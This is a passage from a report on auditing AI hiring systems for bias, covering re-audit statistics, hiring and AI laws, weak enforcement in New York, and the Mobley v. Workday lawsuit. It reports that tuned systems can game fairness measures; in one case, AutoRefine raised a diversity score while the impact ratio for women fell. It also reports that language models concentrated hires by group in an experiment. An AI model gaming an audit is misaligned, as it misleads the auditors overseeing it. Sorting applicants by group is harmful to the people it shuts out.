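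Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than older and smaller ones, even though they did better on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. This trend is a concern even though these models are no longer the newest. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models explore less because they draw firmer conclusions from past results.

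The effect depends partly on the design of the game. When the chance of success was only 10%, GPT-4o's choices were close to random, presumably because frequent failures led it to try other groups. With more realistic odds of 6% to 87%, depending on the job, its index was 0.60 to 0.82. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the average index by 0.70, though some models stayed well above the level of random choice even with those details. A model with full résumés would therefore probably rely less on group membership.

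Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes, and making their answers more random made little difference. The most effective change was adding a bonus of $1/(1+k)$ to the reward, where $k$ is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. The first person hired from a group for a job type earned the model an extra point, as much as a successful choice, and the second earned it half a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the groups more evenly than random choice would.

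This makes sense, because every applicant in the original game had the same 90% chance of success, so a model that gave every doctor's job to the Tufa scored as well as one that treated the groups alike. An employer that rewards only successful hires could likewise see excellent results while its system shut a group out of its best jobs. But the bonus has a drawback when groups have unequal success rates because of something like education. Wu and colleagues note that enforcing diversity can then reduce the number of successful choices.

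## Checking the corrected system and enforcing audits

After moving a threshold, changing a prompt or retraining a model, an organisation has to check whether the change helped. It can repeat the audit that the system failed, but a pass is now weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because the people who made the correction were usually trying to pass that audit.

### Testing on new files

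The second audit needs applications that nobody used in making the correction. Suppose a developer tries 20 variants of a model, each of which accepts about half of all applicants and has a true gap of five percentage points between two groups. The developer tests every variant on 1,000 applicants per group and keeps the one with the smallest gap. Chance typically moves each measurement by about 2.2 points, so if the errors are unrelated, the chosen variant will have a measured gap of about one point. On new applicants, its gap will average five points. Variants of one model make many of the same decisions, so in practice their errors overlap and the apparent improvement from chance is smaller.

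The test also has to be large enough to detect a remaining gap. The employer in the worked example began with a gap of 10 points. If it tests a corrected model on 100 new applicants from each group, and the model selects 50 from A and 45 from B, the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 19 points, so the original gap could still be there. Reducing the margin of error to three points requires testing about 2,100 applicants per group.

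Groups that the correction ignored need testing too. If a system accepts 60% of White men and Black women but 40% of White women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size, its selection rates are equal by sex and by race, but the impact ratio is 0.67 for both White women and Black men. The second audit should also cover age and disability, even if the first one found a problem only with race.

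Finally, the auditor has to check what the correction made worse. The table shows three ways for the employer in the worked example to raise its impact ratio from 0.80 to 1.00. The last two columns assume the employer gives a reliable test to 60 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group.

| Correction | Impact ratio | Accuracy by the managers' labels | True accuracy | Expected passes, A's rejects | Expected passes, B's rejects |
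|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 100% | 95% | 0 | 10 |
| Accept the 100 people wrongly rejected from B | 1.00 | 95% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 100 of B's rejects at random | 1.00 | 95% | 92% | 0 | 10 |
| Reject 100 of A's qualified applicants | 1.00 | 95% | 90% | 10 | 10 |

Each of the three corrections leads to a different decision from the managers' for 100 of the 2,000 applicants, so all three look equally good in the employer's records, and slightly worse than no correction. Testing the rejected applicants again would show which correction worked.

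The employer should repeat these checks whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of applicants changes. Karvonen and Marks found that even adding a description of the employer to the prompt can widen a racial gap. An employer may not know that its vendor has replaced a model, so Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advise employers to use contracts that require vendors to give notice of changes. Frequent testing will produce some false alarms, so the employer should confirm a new gap on a second batch of files before anyone adjusts the system again.

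### When the measure becomes the target

Testing the corrected system on new files removes the luck involved in picking the best of many variants, but it doesn't help if the measure has stopped tracking fairness. A measure is useful evidence when it tends to improve only if applicants get fairer treatment. Training on the measure rewards anything that improves it, whether or not applicants benefit, and the system will then score just as well on new files.

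A redacted system can pass a matched-input test regardless of what it has learned from the remaining clues. Similarly, AutoRefine, the program that rewrites job advertisements, improved its diversity score on one dataset while the impact ratio for women fell.

The second audit should therefore include at least one measure that the developers did not use. If they trained a model to treat different names alike, the auditor could vary dialect or college instead, and compare selection rates among real applicants. The auditor should choose these tests and withhold the test files from the team that tunes the system, because a team that sees them will eventually tune the system to them. Audited organisations can also present a system as fairer than it is.

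Group data need similar protection. Barach recommends using protected traits only in the audit, never in the scoring model. Decisions the audit flags should go to a person rather than be reversed automatically, since a faulty audit could harm the people it is meant to protect.

### What the laws require

No law in the table below requires this whole procedure. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring an ordinary output audit. It was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

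| Law | Data | Outputs | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Records of the tool's real use, or test data if there are too few | Yearly impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | The employer publishes the figures but need not correct anything under this law |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | No use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group | No use of AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment | The discriminatory effect is itself a violation |
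| US federal disparate-impact law | No special rule for AI | No unjustified harm to a protected group | The employer may have to justify the practice or replace it |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Developers must examine their data for bias and act on what they find | Testing and monitoring, with no fixed impact ratio | The developer must correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules |

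The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the city requires an independent auditor to have audited the tool within the past year. Auditors don't qualify if they work for the employer or vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The city has no list of approved auditors.

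The rules on data are looser. An audit can combine records from several employers, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Pooling of this kind hid most of the disparities at pymetrics. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other employers' records, so the audit may include none of its own applicants. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and cannot infer an applicant's race or sex when it is missing. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. The required calculations don't cover age or disability, or account for whether applicants were qualified.

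From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people about these tools but not to audit them, as Cunningham and Witt explain. However, courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test, whereas in New York a published audit with bad results could help someone sue.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four that deals directly with training data. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. It also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is close to a duty to re-audit. But developers of hiring systems generally carry out the assessment themselves, and the Act doesn't prescribe a way to check whether labels are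 wrong.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed their start for employment and credit systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the regulation also extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. That may help auditors in the position of the Dutch researchers, who had no individual data on students' migration background.

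US federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact law since an April 2025 executive order directed them to stop using the theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to find evidence themselves that a federal investigator might otherwise have obtained.

### Whether New York's audits happen

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

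These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have notified applicants by email. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers could use the same model and only one of them need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

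Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may perform that well, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The researchers calculate that an employer could be fined at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes their suggestion that lawyers may therefore advise companies that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence of bias. This plausibly explains the high ratios, but the researchers could not test it because nobody outside the companies has the unpublished audits.

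More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits by early November 2024, though they had trouble locating and reading them. The city has no central register, so anyone comparing audits has to search employers' websites.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

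Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The city had picked the 32 companies from publications that listed employers with public audits. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about employers that had published nothing, and their compliance could well be worse.

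The city mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that it had not received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. The low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants often can't tell whether a tool has screened them, and when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt mention one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

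The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits and checks on whether employers repeat them each year. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, so the largest gap in enforcement remains.

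### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American lawsuit over AI hiring shows how hard it is to get data for an audit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform. All of them rejected him. Mobley and the plaintiffs who joined later claim that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

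The court dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025, it allowed the plaintiffs to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that it could decide whether the system harms older applicants for all of them together, even though they had different qualifications and applied to different employers. The court required only substantial allegations at this stage, so the order is not a finding that the tools discriminate.

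Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. HR Dive reported that in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. In July, she refused to allow an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had also let claims under California law proceed in June. That law can make a vendor directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Local Law 144, by contrast, makes only employers and employment agencies responsible for the audit.

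The plaintiffs have had less success in obtaining evidence. Workday tests its tools for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain those data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The judge did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports, since it hires with the same tools.

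Protecting such tests may encourage companies to run them, because a bad result is less likely to end up in court. But it also lets a company mention its bias testing in public while withholding the data from people it may have harmed.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. They say more than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

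Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of these people. It also says that the three disputed features work differently, that each customer decides whether to turn them on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

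It also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. People who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected, so they would describe rejections at both kinds of employer whether or not the tools were biased. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer, which can't be calculated without their ages.

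The plaintiffs' long runs of rejections don't establish whether the software discriminates either, because they don't show how similar younger applicants fared. The court has not yet decided that question, and Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.
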